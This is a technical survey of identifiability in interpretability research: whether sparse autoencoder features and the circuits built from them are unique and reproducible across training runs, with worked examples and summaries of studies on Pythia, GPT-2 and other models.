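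The theorem requires samples of every combination of k features, and k + 1 random samples of each are enough with probability one. For 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. For 4,096 features and k = 40, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁸ samples, whereas Nelson and his coauthors trained on 512 million tokens. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

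Even when the dictionary is unique, an SAE may not find it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, generated 50,000 samples from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Hillar and Sommer's formula for random draws gives a probability of at least 95% that this many samples determine the dictionary. A *TopK* SAE, which keeps only the k largest strengths, recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97. A standard SAE, which penalises the total strength, reached 0.63 on the same data.

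### Three directions in a plane

A dictionary with three directions shows how one activation can have two circuits:

```
a = (1, 0)        b = (0, 1)        c = (1, 1)/√2
```

Any two of these directions are linearly independent, but a + b = √2 c, so the spark is 3. This guarantees unique codes when at most one direction can be active (k = 1), but not when two can be (k = 2). For example, the activation (1, 1) can only be written as √2 c when k = 1, but it can also be written as a + b when k = 2.

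Now suppose a downstream component adds the two coordinates, so its input is 2. With the code √2 c, the component receives one edge, which contributes 2, while with the code a + b it receives two edges, which contribute 1 each. A researcher could report either circuit without making an error in the dictionary, the weights or the arithmetic.

Intervening on the features doesn't show which dictionary is correct. Removing c changes the activation to (0, 0) and the component's input to 0. Removing a changes the activation to (0, 1) and the input to 1. Both predictions are correct because they describe different edits to the same activation.

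A sparsity penalty can distinguish between the two decompositions. A penalty on total strength favours √2 c, which has a total of 1.41, over a + b, which has a total of 2. But this difference comes from the SAE's training objective, and the downstream component computes the same sum either way.

The example also shows that a looser coherence condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, does not guarantee uniqueness, although *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) says it does. The dictionary has coherence μ = 0.71, so it meets the condition at k = 2 but still allows two codes.

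### Where SAEs depart from the theory

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards the necessary spark. If an encoder could recover every k-sparse code f from Df, no two such codes could produce the same activation. However, the training loss measures only how well the decoded output reproduces the activation. In the three-direction example, an encoder that encodes (1, 1) as √2 c reconstructs it perfectly but never returns a + b.

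The uniqueness proofs also assume perfect reconstruction. When some error is acceptable, almost dependent directions threaten uniqueness nearly as much as dependent ones. Two directions one degree apart are independent, but swapping one for the other moves an activation of length one by only 0.017, or about 0.0003 when squared. Nelson and his coauthors' standard TopK SAE had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length one from the language model Pythia-160M, which leaves room for many such substitutions.

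The encoder adds another difficulty. It usually multiplies the activation by one matrix and keeps the largest results. If it scores (1, 1) by its overlap with each direction in the example, the scores are 1 for a, 1 for b and 1.41 for c. With k = 2, it keeps c and either a or b, and reconstructs (2, 1) or (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). A step-by-step method would pick c, subtract its contribution and stop, because nothing would remain. Training can produce better weights than these, but the encoder still has to score every direction at once.

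Nelson and colleagues measured this problem on synthetic data, using a TopK variant that allows negative strengths. Separately trained SAEs learned dictionaries with an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but their codes had an overlap of only 0.49, measured as the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Applying a step-by-step solver to the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.91, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders.

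Correlated features cause a problem that better optimisation would not fix. Let perpendicular unit vectors a and b stand for "animal" and "cat", so that an animal that isn't a cat has activation (1, 0) and a cat has activation (1, 1). A dictionary of a and b represents a cat with a total feature strength of 2. Replacing b with c, the unit vector along (1, 1), reduces that total to 1.41. Training that penalises total strength therefore favours c, and the "animal" feature stops responding to cats. Researchers call this *absorption*. In *splitting*, a related phenomenon, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature found by a small SAE with several narrower ones.

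Absorption also changes the circuit. If a downstream component reads only the "animal" coordinate, it should have one incoming edge, from "animal". With the dictionary with absorption, it has two, one from "animal" and one from the combined "cat" direction.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary under this penalty never contains a feature that is active only when another is. If "cat" implies "animal", for example, the dictionary can't have separate features for both. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a hierarchy of concepts. Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary grows without limit, the optimum keeps dividing the data until each direction in the data has its own feature.

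Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that activations are exactly sparse sums of "atomic" features, and that the data include many varied examples of every combination of K features. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that when an SAE is too small to hold every feature, a nearly optimal SAE still recovers the features that are common enough compared with the total frequency of the features that don't fit.

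Peng and his coauthors extend this result to parent and child features, and predict that a parent lost to splitting will return in a sufficiently large SAE. This prediction differs from Dorrell's conclusion partly because the objectives differ. Peng and his coauthors limit the number of active features, so their objective doesn't penalize describing a cat with two features as long as the limit allows it. Dorrell's unlimited-width result also concerns dictionaries far larger than any that people train.

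Knowing when a hierarchical feature is active doesn't determine its direction. For example, a cat's activation of (1, 1) can be written as 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1), where the first term is the "animal" feature and the second is the "cat" feature. Both features are active on the same inputs in either version. But a downstream component that adds the two coordinates has an edge from "cat" in the first version and not in the second, because the coordinates of (−1, 1) sum to zero.

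### How well separately trained dictionaries agree

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers train several SAEs and compare them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired features across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

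In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev et al. (2026) trained 96 SAEs and estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another run. Peng et al. compared SAEs of different sizes, trained on the outputs of two text-embedding models. The table lists the main results for TopK SAEs.

| Source | Network and dictionary size | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
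| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Features with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 4,096 | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.81 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average chance of a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in another run | About 75% |
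| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 4,096 | Features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 | About 70% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter measure and larger dictionaries, and found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. An average cosine can also hide large differences between features. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent had 0.96. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features.

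The results for different sizes mostly concern common features as well. Seventy per cent of a 4,096-feature dictionary is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, so their persistence is weak evidence about the other 98%. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the features matched. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave matches of at most 15%, so the SAEs' agreement probably reflects more than similarity between the collections.

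They also found parent features that disappeared and then returned as the SAE grew, as their theory predicts. The features no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest. Too tight a limit on active features may therefore have caused the splitting.

Findings conflict on which kind of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength agreed more than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Consistency also depends on the number of active features, k. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability generally rose with training for k = 64 and k = 128 but stayed near zero for k = 256.

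Unstable features can still look meaningful. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted well when it would be active. But the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones covered fewer dimensions, and separate runs found similar subspaces even when they chose different directions within them. This kind of ambiguity changed two edges into four when we rotated the axes of a small layer. It may have a limited effect on a model's main circuits, because removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

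Many of the features that recur across transcoders trained with different seeds may be individual neurons in the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, more than half of the features shared between seeds corresponded to single neurons in most training configurations. Wider transcoders added few new stable features. A researcher could have identified those neurons from the architecture, without training a dictionary.

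### Matching directions with different codes

Two SAEs can learn the same directions but differ in when each feature is active. Nelson and his coauthors prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but sometimes activates different features.

Their measurements suggest this happens in practice. On Pythia-160M, the matched directions of standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between their sets of active features was only 0.40. Each SAE had 40 active features, so about 23 were shared. The step-by-step solver's overlap on these dictionaries was no better, at 0.35, so the encoder isn't the only cause.

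Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds have the same effect on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a feature at one layer and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed's SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

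At the layer where the features are removed, the corresponding error is

```
1 + r² − 2rcρ
```

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions and strengths match, so c = r = 1, but ρ = 0.8. The error is then 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, above the limit of 0.25.

Li also made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder vectors among the features. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly one, but none passed. Two researchers studying an edge in a circuit could therefore agree on a feature's direction but disagree about which inputs it influences.

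### How much the circuit changes between seeds

At least one experiment has compared the feature graphs themselves. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features and k = 32. He used six initialisation seeds, plus a pair of runs that differed only in the order of the training data. The graph between the two layers' features is

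```
W = E J D
```

D contains the earlier layer's feature directions, E contains the later layer's encoder vectors, and J contains the derivatives of the network's computation between the layers. J is the same whichever SAEs we use, so any difference between the graphs from two seeds must come from D and E.

Li tried to reconstruct each seed's graph from another seed's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than a graph with no edges. Pairing the features one to one gave a score of 0.22. Allowing each feature to be a sparse combination of the other SAE's features raised it to 0.57. So the two graphs have a lot in common, but much of it doesn't show up when each node is matched to a single node in the other graph.

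He then considered only the edges between features that were active in the first SAE, since an attribution graph for a prompt shows only active features. The score was 0.85 with all of the second SAE's features available, but 0.47 with only its active ones. Most of this loss came from features that narrowly missed the top 32. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The runs that differed only in data order showed a similar loss.

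The cutoff also affects experiments within a single SAE. In five public pairs of SAEs, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer 74–89% of the time. A graph that keeps the original set of active features does not show any of these changes.

These results don't support the idea that a feature graph is more stable than its features, but they don't rule it out. Li paired features by their vectors, and a pairing chosen to align the edges might have scored higher. The score also depends on edge strengths, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the pattern of connections changed.

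The experiment covers two layers of one small model, and all its SAEs have the same width. No study seems to have measured how a complete task circuit changes when researchers retrain the SAEs with a new seed, or how a feature graph changes with dictionary width. Song and colleagues argue that circuits built on shifting features are suspect, but they didn't compare any circuits.

### Making SAEs more consistent

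Some remedies change the SAE to fit the theory better. Standard SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they often use two entries for opposite directions. When Nelson and his coauthors allowed negative strengths, the overlap between active features on Pythia-160M rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and the average cosine between directions from 0.81 to 0.87, but reconstruction became slightly worse.

They also added a penalty that keeps directions distinct if they are likely to be active together. It is based on a theorem that if such directions are close enough to perpendicular and the features occur in varied enough combinations, the dictionary and the codes become nearly unique as the reconstruction error shrinks. The penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2 but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.53 on Pythia-160M. A step-by-step encoder made the codes almost identical on synthetic data, but on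 both real models it gave the best reconstruction and the least consistent codes of the four versions they tested.

Wang and colleagues instead train an SAE to order its features by requiring the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct the activations as well as possible. They prove that this recovers the true features in order of frequency when the dictionary is already unique apart from order and scale. Ordering therefore removes a harmless ambiguity in how the features are arranged, but isn't enough by itself to single out one of several different dictionaries. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the earliest features were more consistent than those of comparable SAEs, but average consistency over all features was lower.

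Another approach is to keep the features that many runs find. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and had fewer unstable features. However, further training moved some features back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Researchers can also constrain a dictionary by how the next layer uses it.

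It may be possible to identify unreliable features without retraining. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a classifier that uses six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each feature is active. Researchers could use this score to flag doubtful nodes in a circuit.

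Dictionaries that are more consistent across seeds aren't necessarily closer to the network's own variables. If absorption lowers the training loss, SAEs trained from every seed may learn the same "animal except cats" feature, and the resulting circuits would all contain the same extra edge. Inconsistent dictionaries can also be close to the true features. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true ones, the best-matching learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions. The similarity between dictionaries from different runs was only 0.77, because the runs used the spare features differently.

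## Using structure and features to identify each other

Neither structure nor features has to be identified first. Some researchers estimate both together and use an assumption about the structure to choose the features. Assuming a particular graph would be circular, so they assume only that the true graph is sparse, meaning it has few edges. If every wrong choice of features adds edges, the solution with the fewest edges must have the right features and the right graph.

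Rotating the axes of the two-edge layer by 45 degrees doubled the number of edges, but if its weights had been equal, rotating both layers together would have added none. A theorem of this kind therefore needs conditions under which wrong features always add edges.

### Sparse mixing

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) applies this idea to the edges between sources and observations. Source j has an edge to observation i if the derivative ∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ is non-zero anywhere, so the graph is the pattern of non-zero entries in the Jacobian, the matrix of these derivatives. The method requires independent sources but no labels or other auxiliary variables.

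Their *structural sparsity* condition says that for each source, there must be a set of observations that have only that source in common. For example:

```
x1 depends on s1 and s2
x2 depends on s2 and s3
x3 depends on s1 and s3
```

Each observation depends on more than one source, but s₁ is the only source that x₁ and x₃ share, and other pairs of observations single out s₂ and s₃ in the same way. Zheng and colleagues assume that the mixing is smooth and invertible and that one further technical condition holds. They prove that any model that fits the data exactly, with no more edges than the true one, recovers every source up to order and a separate invertible function of each. The pattern of edges is then identifiable too.

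The clearest example of wrong sources adding edges is a linear mixture of Gaussian sources, where ordinary ICA can't detect a rotation. Suppose s₁ affects x₁ and x₂, s₂ affects x₃ and x₄, and both affect x₅. This graph has six edges. If we rotate the sources by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees, both new sources affect each of the first four observations, so the graph needs at least eight edges. Both sets of sources give the same data distribution, so the only reason to prefer the true ones is that they need fewer edges.

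Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear mixtures with randomly drawn weights. For every group of two or more sources, they count the observations the group affects and subtract the rank of the matrix that marks the shared observations, to correct for overlap. The result must exceed the number of observations affected by any one source in the group. In the example, the result is 5 − 1 = 4, which exceeds the three observations each source affects.

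Counting edges can't decide between solutions with the same number of edges. For example, the earlier mixture x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂ had a second solution with independent variables v₁ and v₂. In the true solution, x₁ depends only on s₁, and x₂ depends on both s₁ and s₂. In the second, x₂ depends only on v₁, and x₁ depends on both v₁ and v₂, so both graphs have three edges. Structural sparsity fails here because s₂ affects only x₂, which also depends on s₁.

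Even in the three-source example, which satisfies structural sparsity, an alternative solution can have as many edges as the true graph, which has six. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's construction works for any three continuous observations, and it makes x₁ depend on one variable, x₂ on two and x₃ on three, for a total of six edges. Sparsity alone therefore does not identify the sources here, and only the technical condition excludes this solution. That condition requires the derivatives to vary enough across inputs. It also requires that a single fixed matrix, with the same zeros as the change of variables between the two solutions, can turn the true pattern of edges into the other one. Zheng and colleagues expect the condition to hold almost always, but the six-edge alternative violates it.

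Structural sparsity fails if the true graph is dense. Zheng and colleagues imagine recording animals in a safari park with all the microphones close together, so that almost every animal affects every recording. A simple law doesn't guarantee sparsity. For example, the angle of a shadow depends on countless rays of sunlight, all acting in nearly the same way.

In an experiment on drawings of triangles, their method recovered the rotation, width, height and grey level without labels. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem counts edges in the mixing function, from sources to observations, while the method penalised the Jacobian of the inverse function. The inverse can be much denser than the mixing. If all the weights in the three-source example are 1, the mixing matrix has six non-zero entries and its inverse has nine.

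*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends this approach to general nonlinear mixtures with more observations than sources. Superposition is the opposite case.

### Sparse influence over time

In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) assume instead that the hidden variables influence one another sparsely over time. They also allow for observed actions that each affect only a few variables. Their method recovers the variables and learns a graph over them at the same time, rather than recovering the variables first.

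Their example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, with a controller that steers the robot. The hidden variables are the three positions. Each position depends on its own previous value, the tree can block the robot or the ball, the robot can kick the ball, and the controller affects only the robot. The graph therefore has seven edges. The positions must be independent of one another given the previous positions and actions, so no position can influence another within the same time step.

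Suppose the noise in each position is Gaussian with the same fixed variance. The iVAE theorem can't rule out rotations in this case, but sparsity can. If we replace the tree and ball positions with two blends, their sum and difference, each blend generally depends on the previous values of both blends and on the robot. The robot also depends on both blends, and the graph has ten edges.

The proof establishes the graph before it separates the variables. If the past and the actions change the hidden variables in enough different ways, only a fixed linear map can relate the true variables to the learned ones. If the influences also vary enough, any learned graph that fits the data must contain the true graph, up to the names of the variables. If the learned graph is also allowed no more edges than the true graph, the two must be identical. At this point, the learned variables may still be mixtures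 of the true ones.

To separate them, Lachapelle and colleagues add a condition on the graph. Each variable must be the only member of some intersection of these sets: the parents of a variable, the children of a variable, and the variables that an action affects. The tree's only parent is itself, the ball's only child is itself, and the robot is the only variable that is both a parent and a child of the robot. More generally, the condition holds if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables influence each other.

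Actions alone can be enough to identify the true axes. Suppose three actions each shift a different pair of three variables, the same pattern as in the three-source example. If the direction of each shift varies with the circumstances, the shifts from one action fill a plane, and any two planes meet along a true axis. Rotated axes would need more than six edges to describe all three planes. If an action always moved its two variables in the same proportion, its shifts would fill only a line and this argument would fail.

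Now suppose there are only two variables, and each influences both itself and the other. If these influences vary enough, the graph has all four possible edges in every solution, so it is identifiable, but the variables aren't, because rotating them doesn't add any edges. The structure is therefore strictly easier to identify than the features in this case, though the graph shows only that each variable influences both.

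In simulations with ten hidden variables, encouraging the right amount of sparsity improved recovery of both the graph and the variables. Most competing methods recovered only linear mixtures of the variables. When the data violated the theorem's assumptions, encouraging sparsity usually still helped, but less.

A later version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), drops the condition on the graph and most of the assumptions about distributions. It uses the graph to determine which variables may remain mixed, much as Jin and Syrgkanis do with surrounding parents.

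Joshi and colleagues describe a related method for language models, the *sparse shift autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. They prove that it recovers the concepts that vary in the data, up to order and scale.

### Training SAEs for sparse connections

An ordinary SAE is trained to make features sparse, with no regard for the connections between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output, and penalise the connections between their features:

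```
loss = reconstruction error of the input
     + reconstruction error of the output
     + (λ / k²) × sum of |∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)|
```

Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs. With tens of thousands of features on each side, the full set of derivatives for a batch of text would have about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side at any word position, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 derivatives to compute per position. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

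On three small Pythia language models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. At a well-chosen λ, reconstruction was only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores were similar. Farnik and colleagues found that the derivatives had become only slightly smaller overall and much more concentrated in a few connections, so the penalty had not simply shrunk them all equally. One of the strongest connections they examined joined two features that both responded to the start of negative contractions, such as "didn" before "'t".

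A derivative describes the effect of a small change, so it could miss the effect of a large one. When the researchers subtracted 1 from an active input feature (a typical value was 2.5), the derivative predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the exceptions, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, because the intervention pushed it past the point where it switches off. A graph drawn from the derivatives would leave out the edges between those pairs of features.

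Farnik and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. Connections were sparser in trained networks than in random ones with either kind of SAE, and the penalty produced a much larger relative improvement in the trained networks. So training seems to create some of the sparse structure that the method finds.

The penalty doesn't make the features identifiable. It favours dictionaries with few strong connections, but several quite different pairs could do equally well, and Farnik and colleagues don't prove that the best pair is unique. Extra features also make it easier to find sparse connections. On the largest Pythia model tested, each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. The Local Interaction Basis doesn't have these extra features, which may be why its interactions stayed fairly dense in language models.

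### Eigenvalues that survive a change of basis

Another way to take the next layer into account is to look for a property of the computation that stays the same when the features are mixed. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) describes the forward pass as a system that changes over time, with the layers as time steps. At a given word position, the residual stream x is the state, and the information attention brings in is an outside input u. A layer turns x into the next state, F(x, u).

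F is nonlinear, but a suitable list of measurements of the state can still change linearly. Suppose the state has two coordinates, p and q, there is no outside input, and a layer computes

```
next p = 0.5 p
next q = 0.9 q + p²
```

The next value of q isn't a linear function of p and q. But if we add p² to the list, its next value is (0.5 p)² = 0.25 p², and every measurement is now a linear function of the previous ones:

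```
| next p  |     | 0.5   0     0    |   | p  |
| next q  |  =  | 0     0.9   1    | × | q  |
| next p² |     | 0     0     0.25 |   | p² |
```

The eigenvalues of this matrix A are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. They are the factors by which particular combinations of measurements (*modes*) grow or shrink from one layer to the next. If we mix the measurements with an invertible matrix T, A becomes TAT⁻¹. Whenever Av = λv, we also have (TAT⁻¹)(Tv) = λ(Tv), so the eigenvalues don't change. This holds only if we use the same T before and after the layer. It also applies only to mixtures of the measurements already on the list, because a list that contains different information may give a matrix with different eigenvalues.

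Dhor and Chen argue that the standard SAE objective omits the property this argument depends on, which is that features predict their own values in the next layer. The objective rewards only sparse reconstruction of one layer's activations. When they took the 32 most frequently active features from public SAEs for three language models, the prediction error was 52–64%, compared with 35–45% for random directions. This result depended heavily on how they chose the 32 features. When they chose them by variance instead, the SAEs did better than Dhor and Chen's own list of measurements.

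### How reproducible the eigenvalues are

Dhor and Chen prove that if the list of measurements is closed, as in the example with p², the error in the estimated eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2), where M is the number of samples. Four times as much data should therefore halve the error. They tested this by estimating A separately on two halves of the data, matching the two sets of eigenvalues, and recording the largest difference between matched values.

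| Model | Fitted exponent (theory: −0.5) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 |

At GPT-2 small's rate, halving the error would take about 11 times as much data. Even on Qwen3-8B-Base, the exponent for the median difference was −0.338, so most eigenvalues converged more slowly than the theorem predicts.

They also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for features that predicted the next layer's features poorly. At the same sparsity, the difference between the eigenvalues from the two halves fell by 41%, from 0.0170 to 0.0101, but the average similarity between features from different training seeds also fell, from 0.526 to 0.428. This is some of the most direct evidence from a real network that a structural property can become more reproducible while the features become less so.

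The eigenvalues also depend on how one models attention. Attention's output is partly predictable from the state, so it isn't really an outside input. When Dhor and Chen removed the predictable part, the eigenvalues changed five to nine times as much as they differed between the two halves of the data.

The eigenvalues also could not show that two networks were versions of the same model. Dhor and Chen compared three copies of Pythia-160M that had the same architecture and training data but different initial weights. In all nine comparisons (three pairs at three depths), the eigenvalues differed by at least 4.6 times the sampling error, so the test classified every pair as distinct. The copies still tended to be closer to one another than to other models. Dhor and Chen attribute the failure to fitting a separate list of measurements to each network, which adds an error that more data won't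 remove. The copies might also compute somewhat differently, since they have different weights.

### What eigenvalues leave out

The modes were poor guides to a known circuit. On the indirect-object task, Dhor and Chen removed directions from GPT-2 small's activations and measured how much of its preference for the correct name disappeared. Removing the eight most relevant modes eliminated 25% of this preference, while removing eight principal components eliminated 60%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%. The choice of modes was also unstable. When the researchers selected the 16 most relevant modes using different samples of data, the median agreement between the subspaces those modes spanned was only 0.29.

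Dhor and Chen prove that modes and principal components can't all coincide when the modes aren't perpendicular, since principal components always are. They conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". However, the principal components' advantage in predicting activations shrank from 0.48 for the next layer to 0.12 for nine layers ahead, on a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction and 1 is the accuracy of random directions.

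Even knowing the eigenvalues exactly wouldn't identify a circuit, because different graphs can have the same eigenvalues. In the two-edge example, applying the same shear to both layers added a third edge but left the eigenvalues at 2 and 1. The eigenvalues describe how quickly patterns grow or shrink between layers, but not which component or feature influences which.

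## Whether one behaviour has one circuit

Graphs of features change between training runs partly because their nodes change. Using neurons or attention heads as nodes avoids this problem, because the architecture fixes them. If researchers can identify a task circuit without identifying features, they should be able to do it with these nodes, since they only have to choose which known connections to keep. But several different circuits usually pass the same tests, both in tiny networks and in language models.

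### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

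They then interpreted these circuits by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to the two inputs like this:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 0.7 count as 1, it computes AND. Both interpretations are valid if the later neurons also have gates that fit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. This is an undercount because the method required each gate to occupy a single neuron.

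In this network, the structure was far less ambiguous than its meaning. Without any hypothesis about what the neurons represent, the test ruled out more than 99.9% of the possible circuits, leaving 85. Many of those it ruled out were bound to fail, for example because they didn't use one of the inputs. Some of the 85 may differ only by a harmless extra connection, but this can't explain every case. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a similar XOR network in which equally good circuits use the same neurons, but neither circuit contains the other.

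Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and counted each combination of a circuit and an interpretation as one explanation. No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5. These figures are lower bounds, because the count covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

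These totals don't show how much of the growth came from structure and how much from interpretation. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) reports that wider layers also lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much larger. In one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits, so any circuit that works for the earlier layers can be completed in at least 3,209 ways.

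### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can check every subset of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so Chen and colleagues searched for counterexamples. They trained masks to find a circuit that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. Then they searched again, with an added penalty for reusing edges:

```
overlap penalty = (sum of p(e) over edges e in the first circuit)
                  / (number of edges in the model)
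```

Here p(e) is roughly the probability that the search currently keeps edge e. The other terms in the objective still reward accuracy and small size.

Two circuits found for the indirect-object task had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is very small, though about twice what chance would give. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On tests of grammar and Python documentation, the penalised searches produced circuits that overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

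The two indirect-object circuits overlap more in their components than in their edges. Each includes about 70% of GPT-2's components, and 64% of the components in either circuit appear in both. But two random selections of this size would overlap by about 54% on the same measure, so the shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Other search methods also produced different circuits for the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

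The least similar pair of circuits found by edge pruning overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the correct name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. So some of the ambiguity comes from testing only a small part of the model's behaviour.

### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues continued the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for the indirect-object task. The circuits averaged 929 edges and used 7,382 different edges in total, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. The researchers take this small overlap as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But those 11 edges alone gave the correct answer on more than 90% of prompts, so they look rather like one. Many of the other 900 or so edges in each circuit may add only the last few points of accuracy.

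The researchers then searched within the 11 edges and found three that were 86.7% accurate by themselves. They form a single path:

```
input → first MLP layer → values of one late attention head → output
```

They argue that even these edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This difference is hard to explain by the path alone, because removing one edge already breaks the path.

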